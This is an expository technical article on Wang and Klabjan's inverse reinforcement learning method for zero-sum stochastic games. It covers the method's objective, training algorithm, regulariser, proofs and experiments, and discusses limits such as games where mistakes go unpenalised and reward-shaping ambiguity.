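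If the sign of every payoff is reversed, the equilibrium becomes down and left, with a value of −1. The same calculation gives −0.8 and −1.9, which differ from that value by 0.2 and 0.9, a sum of 1.1. The observer therefore prefers the true payoffs to the reversed ones. An observer who assumed equilibrium play would have rejected the true payoffs, because $f^E$ sometimes plays down, which an equilibrium strategy would do only if down were as good as up.

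The method still assumes the experts play fairly well. If they do, their margins under the true reward are small, so the true reward is among the candidates that score well. It may not score best, because another reward may make the recorded mistakes seem less harmful. Wang and Klabjan expect a positive gap to remain even under the reward they choose.

Their objective resembles the Nash gap of the recorded play, but it uses equilibrium policies instead of best responses. It is never larger than the Nash gap and can be smaller, because an equilibrium opponent may not punish a mistake that a best-responding opponent would exploit.

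### How the algorithm searches

A table of policies would be too large for the chasing game, so Wang and Klabjan use neural networks for the reward and for both players' policies. Each network has two layers of 256 units. Its inputs are the coordinates of the four players and the differences in coordinates between each predator and each prey. The algorithm then repeats three operations:

1. In every iteration, it holds the reward fixed and trains $f$ and $g$ towards an equilibrium under that reward.
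2. After every 1,000 iterations, it estimates the Nash gap of $f$ and $g$. If the gap is 3 or more, training continues with the same reward.
3. If the gap is below 3, it makes 20 small changes to the reward, each based on a random batch of 64 demonstrations, and then returns to training the policies.

In a run of 500,000 iterations the reward therefore changes at most 10,000 times. The policies get most of the training because the margins are meaningful only near an equilibrium. If $f$ and $g$ approximated $f^*$ and $g^*$ poorly, the experts might outperform them, and the measured sum could be negative.

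With a discount factor of 0.9, a gap of 3 in discounted reward amounts to 0.3 per step for the two players together. Wang and Klabjan aim for a standard deviation of about 2.2 in the reward, so the test allows some error, but not much. The estimate of the gap tends to be too low because the algorithm measures it with trained opponents, and an opponent that falls short of a best response exposes less of a policy's weakness.

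### Why the expert moves only once

The observer would have to simulate an expert's policy over many steps to measure a margin directly, and play would soon reach states where the demonstrations contain no move for that expert. Wang and Klabjan's objective fills these gaps in the experts' favour, using whatever behaviour makes the sum of the margins smallest. The algorithm simplifies this by using the expert's policy for one step and an equilibrium policy after that.

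For a recorded state $s$ with actions $a$ and $b$, the algorithm simulates two runs of 50 steps from $s$:

- In one run, the minimising player opens with its recorded action $b$, and the maximising player opens with an action from $f^*$.
- In the other run, the maximising player opens with its recorded action $a$, and the minimising player opens with an action from $g^*$.

After the opening move, both players follow the equilibrium policies. The algorithm subtracts the discounted reward of the run that opens with $a$ from that of the run that opens with $b$. Cutting the runs off after 50 steps has little effect, because later steps account for less than 0.5% of the total weight.

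The average difference has a simple interpretation. Let $V^*(s)$ be the game value when play starts from $s$, and let

$$Q^*(s,a,b)=R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V^*(s').$$

If the policies are exactly at equilibrium, the difference is on average the sum of two one-step losses, one for each expert:

$$\ell_f(s,a)=V^*(s)-\sum_{b'}g^*(b'\mid s)\,Q^*(s,a,b'),$$

$$\ell_g(s,b)=\sum_{a'}f^*(a'\mid s)\,Q^*(s,a',b)-V^*(s).$$

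Wang and Klabjan argue that if these losses are small, the experts' losses over the whole game are small too. To see why, let the maximising expert play on against $g^*$. The definition of $\ell_f$ implies that, on average,

$$V^*(s_t)=\ell_f(s_t,a_t)+R(s_t)+\gamma V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

Multiplying by $\gamma^t$ and adding over all steps cancels every $V^*$ except the one at the start, which leaves

$$V^*(s_0)-v(f^E,g^*;R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\ell_f(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

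where play starts from $s_0$. An expert who never loses more than $\delta$ in one step therefore loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in total, or $10\delta$ in the chasing game.

This bound requires a small loss in every state that the expert would reach against $g^*$. The algorithm controls only the average loss over recorded states, which the experts reached while playing each other. That average can be small despite a few large losses, and it excludes states missing from the demonstrations.

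### How the reward changes

Let $s_t^a$ and $s_t^b$ be the states at step $t$ of the runs that open with $a$ and $b$. The starting state is the same in both, so its reward cancels, and the loss for one demonstration is

$$\hat L(R)=\sum_{t=1}^{50}\gamma^t\left[R(s_t^b)-R(s_t^a)\right].$$

The algorithm treats the simulated states as fixed and changes the reward network's parameters in the direction that lowers this sum. This raises the reward of states that follow the maximising expert's recorded move and lowers the reward of states that follow the minimising expert's. In the chasing game, the predators' reward rises for positions they steer towards and falls for positions the prey steer towards. If the experts already play $f^*$ and $g^*$, the two runs have the same distribution and the changes average to zero.

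Treating the states as fixed ignores part of the effect of changing $R$, because a different reward can have different equilibrium policies, which would have produced different runs. Ignoring this is sometimes harmless, as in the up-and-left game, where a small change in the payoffs doesn't change the equilibrium. But when players randomise at equilibrium, changing the payoffs usually changes how often they choose each action.

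This can make a large difference, as in matching pennies. Suppose that $f^E$ plays heads 60% of the time, $g^E$ plays heads half the time, and the current payoffs are the true ones. Both coins show heads in 25% of the runs that open with $g^E$'s move and in 30% of those that open with $f^E$'s, so the algorithm raises the payoff for two heads. By the same reasoning, it raises the other payoff in the heads row and lowers both payoffs in the tails row. Yet the exact objective is zero for all nearby payoffs, because each player's equilibrium policy makes the opponent indifferent between heads and tails. Without the regulariser, a search that followed the exact slope of the objective would therefore not change the payoffs.

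Another approach is to calculate how the equilibrium changes with the reward. Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What game are we playing?*, built a solver that makes this possible for zero-sum games. As *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2019) explains, the solver takes a payoff matrix and returns a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always. The method compares the predicted probabilities with the observed actions, then uses the implicit function theorem to calculate how changing the payoffs would change the predictions. Wang and Klabjan's update takes much less computation because it needs only the simulated states, but it does not follow the gradient of the objective they set out to minimise.

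### Why the search needs a regulariser

Like the Nash gap, the two margins shrink with the scale of the reward, so an unrestricted search would end at the zero reward. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because it adds the same amount to both values in the objective.

Wang and Klabjan deal with both problems by adding a regulariser, a penalty that depends on the reward alone:

$$\phi(R)=0.25\,\Big(\operatorname{cov}(R,\bar D)+\big|\operatorname{mean}(R)\big|+\big|\operatorname{var}(R)-5\big|\Big).$$

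Here $\bar D(s)$ is the average of the four distances between a predator and a prey. The algorithm calculates the covariance, mean and variance over the states in each batch of 64 demonstrations. The mean term stops the rewards from drifting up or down together, and the variance term stops them from shrinking to zero. The mean and variance don't have to match their targets exactly. If the players' mistakes lose them enough reward, the observer can lower the total by shrinking the reward somewhat, even with the penalty included, so worse demonstrations favour a flatter reward.

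The covariance term favours rewards that fall as the average distance grows, which builds in knowledge specific to this game, that predators want to be near prey. Wang and Klabjan adapted the idea from Lin and colleagues, whose soccer experiments showed how much an observer gains from knowing the structure of the reward. Lin and colleagues used correlations among the entries of the reward, whereas this term links the reward to a measured feature of the state.

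The true reward in the chasing game depends instead on the distance between the more isolated prey and its nearest predator. Suppose the two prey are four steps apart. Whether both predators sit on the same prey or each sits on a different one, two of the four predator-prey distances are 0 and two are 4, so the average is 2. But the predators' true reward is −4 in the first position and 0 in the second. The covariance term cannot distinguish these positions, so the observer has to learn from the demonstrations that the predators should split up.

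The regulariser still strongly influences where the search begins. Wang and Klabjan train the reward network on $\phi$ alone for 5,000 iterations before they use any demonstrations. The reward that minimises $\phi$ is the negative average distance, shifted to a mean of zero and rescaled to a variance of 5. Writing the covariance term requires some knowledge of the players' aims, and another game would need a different feature.

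### Finding the equilibrium

The algorithm also needs a way to find $f^*$ and $g^*$ for each new reward. Holding the reward fixed, let $v_s(f,g)$ be the value when play starts from state $s$, and let $N$ be the number of states. An equilibrium policy for the maximising player is one that maximises

$$F(f)=\min_g\frac1N\sum_s v_s(f,g),$$

the average result against the opponent who exploits $f$ best.

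If both players improve at the same time, each adjusting to the other, play can cycle. In matching pennies, if $f$ favours heads, $g$ moves towards tails, then $f$ follows to tails, $g$ moves to heads, and so on. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, explain that such cycles can persist even when both players know the exact direction of improvement. They also cite a 1990 result by Anne Condon on a simple class of stochastic games. Play can cycle if both players switch to a best response each time, but it converges if one player improves by a standard method while the other always best-responds.

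Wang and Klabjan also train the two players unequally. To find $f^*$, they train an opponent to exploit the current $f$, change $f$ slightly to do better against that opponent, and repeat. The opponent gets nine updates for every one that $f$ gets, has a learning rate three times as high, and trains alone for the first 5,000 of every 50,000 iterations. They find $g^*$ in a separate run with the roles reversed.

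Both sides learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method for improving a policy by trial and error. The players start from 64 random states and play ten steps from each. A further network predicts the discounted reward from every state, and the algorithm compares what happened with the prediction. For the maximising player, the surprise at step $t$ is

$$\delta_t=R(s_t)+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t),$$

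where $\hat V$ is the prediction. A weighted sum of $\delta_t$ and the later surprises estimates the advantage of the action at step $t$, meaning how much better it was than the policy's usual choice. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It also removes the incentive to change any action's probability by a large factor at once, because the estimates come from play under the old policy and become unreliable as the new policy moves away from it.

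### Why the objective has no false peaks

Methods that climb by small steps can get stuck on a local maximum, a policy that no small change improves even though a much better one exists. This cannot happen in matching pennies, because if $f$ shows heads with probability $p$, then $F=-|2p-1|$, which has a single peak at $p=\tfrac12$. In a stochastic game, the effect of a choice in one state depends on the choices in others, so $F$ can have a much more complicated shape. Wang and Klabjan prove in Proposition 1 that every local maximum of $F$ is also a global one if the policy is a table with separate probabilities for each state.

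Their proof starts from a policy $f$ that is a local maximum and constructs an opponent's policy that forms an equilibrium with it.

1. Consider only opponents who never randomise. There are finitely many, and at least one of them is a best response to $f$. Every opponent who is not a best response does worse by at least some fixed amount, so a small enough change to $f$ cannot turn any of them into one.
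2. Suppose that in some state a small shift in $f$'s probabilities would improve its result against all of the current best responses. By step 1, the best response to the new policy is still one of these opponents, so $F$ would rise. Since $f$ is a local maximum, no such shift exists.
3. A theorem of alternatives, a standard result about systems of linear inequalities, then guarantees that the best responses can be mixed in each state so that no shift in $f$'s probabilities there improves its result against the mixture.
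4. Against this mixture, no action has a positive advantage, and every action that $f$ uses has an advantage of exactly zero. Otherwise $f$ could gain by moving probability from a worse action to a better one. So $f$ is a best response to the mixture.
5. The mixture, $\tilde g$, is also a best response to $f$, since it combines only best responses. For any other policy $f'$,

$$F(f')\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_s v_s(f',\tilde g)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_s v_s(f,\tilde g)\;=\;F(f).$$

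The first inequality in step 5 holds because $F(f')$ is computed against the worst opponent for $f'$, and the second holds because $f$ is a best response to $\tilde g$. So no policy does better than $f$.

In matching pennies, if $f$ shows heads 60% of the time, $g$'s only best response is to show tails, and $f$ can improve by showing heads less often. If $f$ shows heads 50% of the time, heads and tails are both best responses for $g$. Showing heads more often would help $f$ against an opponent who always shows heads but hurt against one who always shows tails, so no change helps against both. $f$ is indifferent against an equal mixture of these two opponents, which is the equilibrium policy for $g$.

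The example also shows why it matters that the algorithm trains a single opponent, while the proof considers all the best responses at once. If that opponent shows tails when $f$ is at 50%, the update pushes $f$ away from equilibrium, and the opponent has to switch to heads before the updates push it back. Wang and Klabjan acknowledge that the update should take every best response into account and suggest training several opponents as future work.

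### What the proposition leaves open

Even without false peaks, training might not reach the true one, or might take a long time to do so. Daskalakis and colleagues later proved a bound on the training needed for tabular policies. Both players follow policy gradients, but one learns much more slowly, so the faster player approximates a best response. The slower player's policies then come within $\epsilon$ of optimal on average, after a number of games that grows only polynomially in $1/\epsilon$, the size of the game and a measure of how hard some states are to reach.

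The proof uses learning rates proportional to $\epsilon^{10.5}$ for the slower player and $\epsilon^6$ for the faster one. Ignoring constants, at an error of $\epsilon = 0.1$ the faster player's rate is more than 30,000 times the slower player's. Wang and Klabjan's settings are far from that ratio, so the theorem supports the general design of their solver but not the version they ran.

In *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games*, Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2025) proved convergence for a method more like Wang and Klabjan's, in which an inner loop trains the opponent and an outer loop trains the player. Their method adds a small term to the payoff so that the opponent has a unique best response, which changes gradually as the player's policy changes. This removes the sudden switches between heads and tails in the example above. The number of steps is again polynomial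 in the size of the game.

These guarantees, like Proposition 1, cover tabular policies. The proof of Proposition 1 relies on being able to change a policy in one state without changing it in others. In a neural network, changing a single parameter usually affects the policy in many states, so the network can reach a point where no small parameter change helps, even though changing the policy in one state alone would. Daskalakis and colleagues left even linear approximations, which are far simpler than neural networks, to future work.

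Proposition 1 also holds the reward fixed, so it does not apply to the outer search for $R$. That search is harder because each candidate reward has its own equilibrium, and Wang and Klabjan do not prove that it converges. One way to make progress is to drop the requirement of an exact equilibrium at every step. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) adds a multiple of the Nash gap to the outer objective, which penalises any departure from equilibrium and lets the search change the outer parameters and the policies together. For games with a suitable regularising term, it proves that small steps in the policies cannot get stuck at a large gap while the outer parameters are fixed.

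Zheng, King and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games*, use the same kind of penalty. Their method avoids calculating how the equilibrium responds to the outer parameters. They show that the whole search gets within $\epsilon$ of a stationary point in roughly $1/\epsilon$ iterations, using roughly $1/\epsilon^3$ samples. At a stationary point, small changes give no first-order improvement, but a better reward may exist elsewhere. So even with this later theory, an observer who minimises an objective like Wang and Klabjan's can't be sure of finding the best reward.

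Changing the objective can make the outer search easier. In *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) choose the reward that minimises how much the observed players could gain by deviating. In a zero-sum game, this quantity is the Nash gap of the recorded policies. Those policies stay fixed as $R$ changes, so the gain from any given deviation is linear in $R$. The Nash gap is the largest of these gains, and a maximum of linear functions is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. For finite games, Goktas and colleagues prove that a simple gradient method finds a suitable reward in polynomial time if the set of allowed rewards is convex. They too must exclude the zero reward from that set.

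Their guarantee assumes that the observed policies are an equilibrium, but the Nash gap is convex in $R$ even if they are not. The more serious obstacle in the chasing game is that calculating the gap requires both players' policies in every state a deviating player might reach. When the observer has only samples of play, Goktas and colleagues search for the reward and the equilibrium policies together and can no longer guarantee convexity.

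## How well does that comparison work, and what does it miss?

Wang and Klabjan tested their method in 2018 on the chasing game, and it beat two older methods by a wide margin. However, the experiment covered only one kind of mistake, and the regulariser provided the observer with useful information about the reward. The objective is also limited because some serious mistakes do not reduce a player's expected reward against an equilibrium opponent, and no experiment of this design would reveal that limitation.

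### The chasing-game experiment

In the chasing game, two predators pursue two prey on a five-by-five grid. Moves always succeed, except that a player who walks into the edge of the grid stays put. Predators do not capture prey, so play continues when they meet. The reward at each step is minus the distance between the more isolated prey and its nearest predator.

Wang and Klabjan trained near-equilibrium policies under this reward and then added mistakes. At every step, each of the four players had a probability $\epsilon$ of making a wrong move. A player who meant to move turned 90 degrees to the left or right instead, and a player who meant to stay moved in a random direction. The three sets of demonstrations used $\epsilon=0.05$, $0.1$ and $0.2$. At the highest setting, all four players acted as intended in only $0.8^4\approx41\%$ of steps.

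The two older methods, the prior-based one by Lin and colleagues and the margin-based one by Reddy and colleagues, both assume equilibrium play. All three methods used the same regulariser. Each inferred reward led to a pair of policies, which played against equilibrium opponents under the true reward. The table gives the policies' losses as a percentage of the game value.

| Method | $\epsilon$ | Correlation with true reward | Predators' loss | Prey's loss |
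|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium comparison | 0.05 | 0.65 | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| Equilibrium comparison | 0.1 | 0.68 | 10.3% | 6.9% |
| Equilibrium comparison | 0.2 | 0.66 | 13.3% | 9.3% |
| Prior-based, rebuilt | 0.05 | 0.28 | 24.1% | 33.5% |
| Prior-based, rebuilt | 0.1 | about 0 | 44.3% | 33.5% |
| Prior-based, rebuilt | 0.2 | 0.12 | 68.5% | 33.0% |
| Margin-based, rebuilt | 0.05 | −0.31 | 197.0% | 38.9% |
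| Margin-based, rebuilt | 0.1 | −0.15 | 100.0% | 41.9% |
| Margin-based, rebuilt | 0.2 | 0.11 | 200.1% | 40.9% |
| Random play | – | – | about 102% | about 27% |

The last row comes from a separate test of the equilibrium solver. In that test, the trained predators scored −20.3 against the trained prey and −14.9 against random prey, while random predators scored −41.1 against the trained prey.

A score of −20.3 means the more isolated prey is about two steps from its nearest predator on average. The recovered predators' losses add about a quarter of a step to that distance. The prey's percentage losses are smaller, but prey also can't lose as much as predators can. The recovered predators lose about a tenth to an eighth as much as random predators, and the recovered prey lose between a sixth and a third as much as random prey. The older methods produced prey that did worse than random play.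 In two of the three settings, the margin-based predators let the isolated prey get about six steps away, which suggests they were running from it.

Wang and Klabjan give one number for each setting and do not report how much the results vary between training runs, so small differences between rows, such as the predators' better result at $\epsilon=0.1$, mean little.

As mistakes become more common, the inferred rewards of different states also move closer together, though their correlation with the true rewards hardly changes. Wang and Klabjan see this as a sign of robustness, because rescaling a reward doesn't change the equilibrium policies. But it also means that the scale of the inferred rewards is a poor measure of how much the players have at stake. If two pairs of players had the same goals but one pair made more mistakes, the observer would conclude that this pair had less at stake.

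The equilibrium solver did well when given the true reward. On the five-by-five grid, it performed about as well as an older gradient-based solver, which Wang and Klabjan had also adapted to neural networks. On a ten-by-ten grid, which has 100 million states, the new solver's predators scored −44.7 against its own prey. The older solver's predators scored −87.4, little better than random predators at −94.2. Wang and Klabjan tested reward inference only on the smaller grid.

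### How much did the regulariser contribute?

The policies' performance might be due mostly to the hint in the regulariser that the reward falls as the average distance between predators and prey grows. Wang and Klabjan considered this objection and argue that, if the hint were enough, the policies should have been good from the start of training.

To check, they looked at the policies after 20,000 of the 500,000 iterations. By then the solver had found good policies for the current reward, but the reward had changed little since its initial training on the regulariser alone. In these early games, the prey went to two diagonally opposite corners and stayed there, and the predators lingered on the diagonal. Under the final policies, the predators instead divided the prey between them, and the prey kept moving away.

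An average-distance reward gives the predators no reason to chase prey in opposite corners, which explains the early behaviour. If the rows and columns are numbered from 0 to 4 and the prey are at $(0,0)$ and $(4,4)$, a predator at $(x,y)$ is $x+y$ steps from one prey and $8-x-y$ steps from the other, so its average distance is 4 wherever it stands. Under the true reward, the same position is very bad for the prey, because each predator can walk to one of these corners and stay there.

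Wang and Klabjan's reply is convincing about the policies. The hint alone leads to very different play, so the demonstrations must have taught the observer that the predators should split up. The reply is less convincing about the correlations. A direct count over all 390,625 states, which Wang and Klabjan do not report, gives a correlation of 0.74 between the true reward and minus the average distance. They don't say which states their correlations cover, so the figures may not be exactly comparable. Still, an observer who ignored the demonstrations and kept the hint would probably have had a higher correlation than any method in the table.

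A reward can correlate well with the true one and still produce bad play, as Arora and Doshi warned. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) measures regret instead of comparing rewards directly. Regret is the most any player could gain under the true reward by changing only their own policy.

The early policies don't show whether the demonstrations would have been enough without the hint, because Wang and Klabjan report no run of their method without the covariance term. They did find that their version of the prior-based method deteriorated drastically unless they used the regulariser in both phases of training.

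### What kind of mistakes did the players make?

In the abstract of the published paper, Wang and Klabjan claim that their algorithm recovers rewards and policies "regardless of the quality" of the demonstrations, but their evidence covers only three rates of one kind of mistake. Each error was independent of the previous ones, and mistaken turns went left as often as right. Even at $\epsilon=0.2$, each player made the intended move 80% of the time.

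Mistakes like these are fairly easy to remove without inferring a reward. Where the equilibrium policy prescribes one move, an observer could train a network to predict the demonstrators' most common move and copy only that. Wang and Klabjan do not compare their method with any form of copying. They also don't report how well the demonstrators played, so it is unclear whether the recovered policies outperformed them.

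Bergerson's review of the field, *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), distinguishes random noise from biases and mental shortcuts, which cause the same kinds of error repeatedly. Many human mistakes are of this repeated kind. In the laboratory experiment in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014), people chose the three actions about equally often but slightly favoured rock, perhaps because it was the leftmost option on their screens. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) cites evidence that players tend to repeat an action that has just won and to switch to the next one in the sequence after a loss. The tennis servers in Anderson and colleagues' study also made the same errors match after match.

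Wang and Klabjan's algorithm would probably handle biased mistakes less well than unbiased ones, because it raises the reward of states that the predators' recorded moves lead to. If predators stray equally to both sides, their mistakes don't favor either side. But a predator that always strayed to the left would make positions on its left look valuable, and more demonstrations would make the observer more confident that they are.

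### Was the comparison with older methods fair?

Wang and Klabjan had to rebuild both older methods to work on such a large game. Their version of the prior-based method compares each move sampled from the recorded play with a random alternative and adds a penalty if the recorded move looks worse. It therefore treats every mistake in the recorded play as a good move. It also gives every inequality the same fixed weight, whereas the original method would ideally weight each one separately. Finally, it estimates the value of each state first and then works out the rewards from those values.

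The margin-based method compares the experts with a growing collection of rival policies. Adding each policy requires computing a new equilibrium, so Wang and Klabjan stopped after ten rounds. Even then, the method took more than three times as long as the other methods. Wang and Klabjan acknowledge that its success probably depends heavily on the number of rival policies.

Wang and Klabjan report no run with error-free demonstrations, which would have separated the effect of the mistakes from the effect of these changes. Both older methods already do poorly at $\epsilon=0.05$. The best evidence that mistakes were partly to blame is that the prior-based predators' loss rises from 24% to 69% as $\epsilon$ rises from 0.05 to 0.2. But the prey's loss stays near 33%, and the margin-based method shows no clear trend for either side. The experiment is better evidence that the new method works at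 this scale than that it works because it drops the optimality assumption.

### Later tests

No one seems to have independently replicated the experiment. Bergerson describes the 2018 results but adds no new test. Fu and colleagues later ran a similar experiment on Keep-Away, a continuous game in which one player tries to reach a landmark and an adversary tries to push it away. They didn't include Wang and Klabjan's method, and their demonstrators were almost perfect, with a regret of 0.011 compared with 41.3 for random play.

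The 2018 results show why copying belongs in such a comparison. A network that copied the demonstrators had a regret of 0.032, compared with 0.033 and 0.067 for the two methods that learned a reward. These differences were small relative to the variation between runs. Copying might do worse with less skilled demonstrators, or if the rules changed after the demonstrations, but the experiment doesn't show how much worse.

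Other researchers have replaced the equilibrium comparison with a model of noisy players. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that methods based on Nash equilibrium may not handle irrational experts, because Nash players never take suboptimal actions. According to Bergerson, the rewards its method inferred in a competitive task had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true rewards, compared with 0.45 for an earlier imitation method. The 0.69 is close to Wang and Klabjan's result, but it comes from a different game.

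More recent papers, including *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026), model the players with a quantal response equilibrium. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) does the same and tests its method on games with eight states, using play generated by its own noise model. This kind of test doesn't show how well the equilibrium comparison would work with real people, whose mistakes may not fit any of these models.

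### The objective and the Nash gap

Let $J(R)=v(f^*,g^E;R)-v(f^E,g^*;R)$ stand for Wang and Klabjan's objective without the regulariser. It is a lower bound on the experts' Nash gap, because an equilibrium policy can't do better than a best response, and it falls short of the gap by

$$\Big[\max_{f'}v(f',g^E;R)-v(f^*,g^E;R)\Big]+\Big[v(f^E,g^*;R)-\min_{g'}v(f^E,g';R)\Big].$$

Each bracket is the reward an equilibrium player misses by not exploiting the expert's mistakes. This reward can be large. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* describes equilibrium strategies as overly conservative against weak opponents for this reason.

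Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case. The winner of a round gets 1 from the loser, and a tie is worth 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time (*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, 2020). The game value is 0. Suppose both experts always play rock. Against an equilibrium opponent, rock wins, loses and ties equally often, so each expert averages 0, the game value. This gives $J=0$, a perfect score. But an opponent who always plays paper would win 1 per round from either expert, so the Nash gap is 2, the largest possible in this game.

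The same happens in every one-shot zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both players use all of their actions. Wang and Klabjan do not discuss this case, but it follows directly from the definition of an equilibrium:

1. Since $f^*$ is a best response to $g^*$, every action that $f^*$ uses must earn the same amount against $g^*$.
2. This amount is the game value $v^*$. Because $f^*$ uses every action, any mixture of actions earns $v^*$ against $g^*$, including the expert's mixture, so $v(f^E,g^*)=v^*$.
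3. The same argument with the players swapped gives $v(f^*,g^E)=v^*$. Therefore $J=v^*-v^*=0$, whatever the experts do.

*Ordered field property for zero-sum stochastic games* (2017) calls a one-shot game completely mixed if every equilibrium strategy uses every action. *On Completely Mixed Stochastic Games* (2017) studies multi-step games of this kind. The argument extends to them because, if both equilibrium policies use every action in every state, every action has a one-step loss of zero, so any sequence of actions also has zero loss.

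In these games, the demonstrations don't help the observer choose between candidate rewards with fully mixed equilibria. All such candidates have $J=0$, the lowest possible value, however much data there is, so the choice between them depends only on the regulariser. In rock-paper-scissors, the true payoffs tie with payoffs that reverse the winner and loser of every round, and with payoffs that double the stakes when rock beats scissors. If both experts always play rock, payoffs under which rock beats everything also tie, because always playing rock is an equilibrium under them.

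This leniency has some benefit, because an observer who assumed equilibrium play would reject the true payoffs as soon as the experts showed a preference for rock. The equilibrium comparison keeps the true payoffs as candidates, but it also keeps unrelated ones. A limit on the Nash gap itself would be stricter, since it would account for how much an opponent could win by exploiting the preference for rock.

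The algorithm's simplified update loses even this benefit. It treats the simulated play as fixed, so in this example it raises the payoffs for the maximising expert's rock and lowers the maximising player's payoffs against the minimising expert's rock. Without a regulariser, small updates would continue until paper no longer beat rock. Both equilibrium policies could then switch to rock, and the updates would stop. The observer would conclude that the experts were right to play rock every time, as if the observer had assumed equilibrium play from the start.

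### When the comparison does penalise mistakes

By the same reasoning, $J$ is positive only if an expert takes some action that the equilibrium policy never uses. Using the equilibrium policy's actions in the wrong proportions does not affect $J$.

Rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action, forfeit, illustrates the difference. Forfeit loses 1 to each of the other three actions and ties with itself. Equilibrium players never forfeit. The table shows how much one player would lose per round against an equilibrium opponent and against an opponent who fully exploits that player's habits.

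| Player's habits | Loss to an equilibrium opponent | Loss to a best-responding opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper and scissors equally often | 0 | 0 |
| Always rock | 0 | 1 |
| Rock 90%, forfeit 10% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Rock, paper and scissors 30% each, forfeit 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first column is the player's contribution to $J$, and the second is the player's contribution to the Nash gap. The last two players contribute equally to $J$, although one is ten times as exploitable as the other. If an expert's only mistakes are occasional forfeits, the two measures agree. They also agreed in the earlier up-and-left game, where both were 0.5, because up and left were still the best replies to the experts' careless play.

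The chasing game probably has both kinds of mistakes. A predator that turns away from a distant prey often loses ground whatever the prey does. The random wrong turns in the demonstrations would have produced many such errors, so the objective was well suited to this test. In other positions, a prey with two good escape routes may have to choose between them at random. If it always took the same one, a predator that noticed could wait on that route, but the equilibrium comparison would not count the habit as a mistake.

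The evaluation had the same limitation, because the recovered policies played only against equilibrium opponents. A recovered prey that always escaped by the same route could score well and still be easy to catch. During training, Wang and Klabjan tested their policies against opponents trained to exploit them, but those tests used the inferred reward. They report no equivalent test under the true reward. In the chasing game, they knew the true reward and could simulate as many games as they wanted, so they could have trained a new opponent against each recovered policy and measured how much it won. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) addresses the harder problem of estimating such weaknesses from recorded play alone.

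## How much can demonstrations say about the reward?

Some ambiguity about the reward remains however much data the observer has. Suppose the observer knows both players' policies exactly, even in states that a real record would leave out. Many rewards still fit these policies if the players are at an equilibrium, and every reward fits if the observer has no idea how rational the players are.

### Changes to the reward that leave play unchanged

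Multiplying the reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves every equilibrium of a zero-sum stochastic game in place. So does potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state and changes the reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,b,s')=R(s,a,b)+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Engineers use shaping to speed up learning. In a soccer game where only goals earn a reward, adding a reward for moving the ball forward gives the learner earlier feedback.

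Over a whole game, the extra terms add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the players do. Step $t$ adds $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})-\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$, so every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that each player's value shifts by the same amount under every pair of policies, so no unprofitable deviation becomes profitable. The game also stays zero-sum, because the minimising player loses whatever extra reward the maximising player receives.

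Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that shaping preserves equilibria with any number of players. Conversely, they proved that if an extra reward depends only on $s$ and $s'$ but does not have the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, it changes the equilibria of some game. Such a reward may still leave the equilibria of a particular game unchanged.

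Shaping can make the players' motives look quite different. Suppose a predator chases one prey, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of minus the distance between them. If the potential is also minus the distance, shaping gives the predator a bonus of $3-0.9\times2=1.2$ for closing the distance from 3 to 2, and a penalty of 0.6 for letting it grow from 3 to 4. Adding this shaping term to the original reward gives $-0.9$ times the distance after the move. A reward based on the distance after the move therefore leads to the same equilibria as one based on the distance before it.

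Other natural-looking bonuses change the game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives the example of the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. If each player instead receives the sum of the two rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, the same change would give both players zero.

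Wang and Klabjan's assumption that the reward depends only on the state removes much of this freedom. A shaped reward still depends only on the state if

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,\Phi(s')$$

is the same for all actions $a$ and $b$ available in $s$. In the chasing game, all four players can stand still, so one possible next state is always the current one. Every state that they can reach in one step must then have the same potential as the current state. Since the players can eventually get from any position to any other, the potential must be the same everywhere, and shaping can only add a constant.

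In other games, some shaping is still possible. Suppose state $x$ always leads to state $y$, and no other state leads to $y$. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 0.9 in $x$ has the same effect as a reward of 1 in $y$, so an observer could not tell from any behaviour which of the two the players value.

### What the observer learns from one equilibrium

These transformations work for every equilibrium of a game. If an observer has seen only one equilibrium, far more rewards are consistent with it. The table shows the maximising player's payoffs in a one-round game where that player chooses a row and the minimising player chooses a column. The observer sees them play Middle and Y.

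| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | (9) | (0) | 1 | (6) |
| Middle | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Bottom | (1) | (8) | 0 | (2) |

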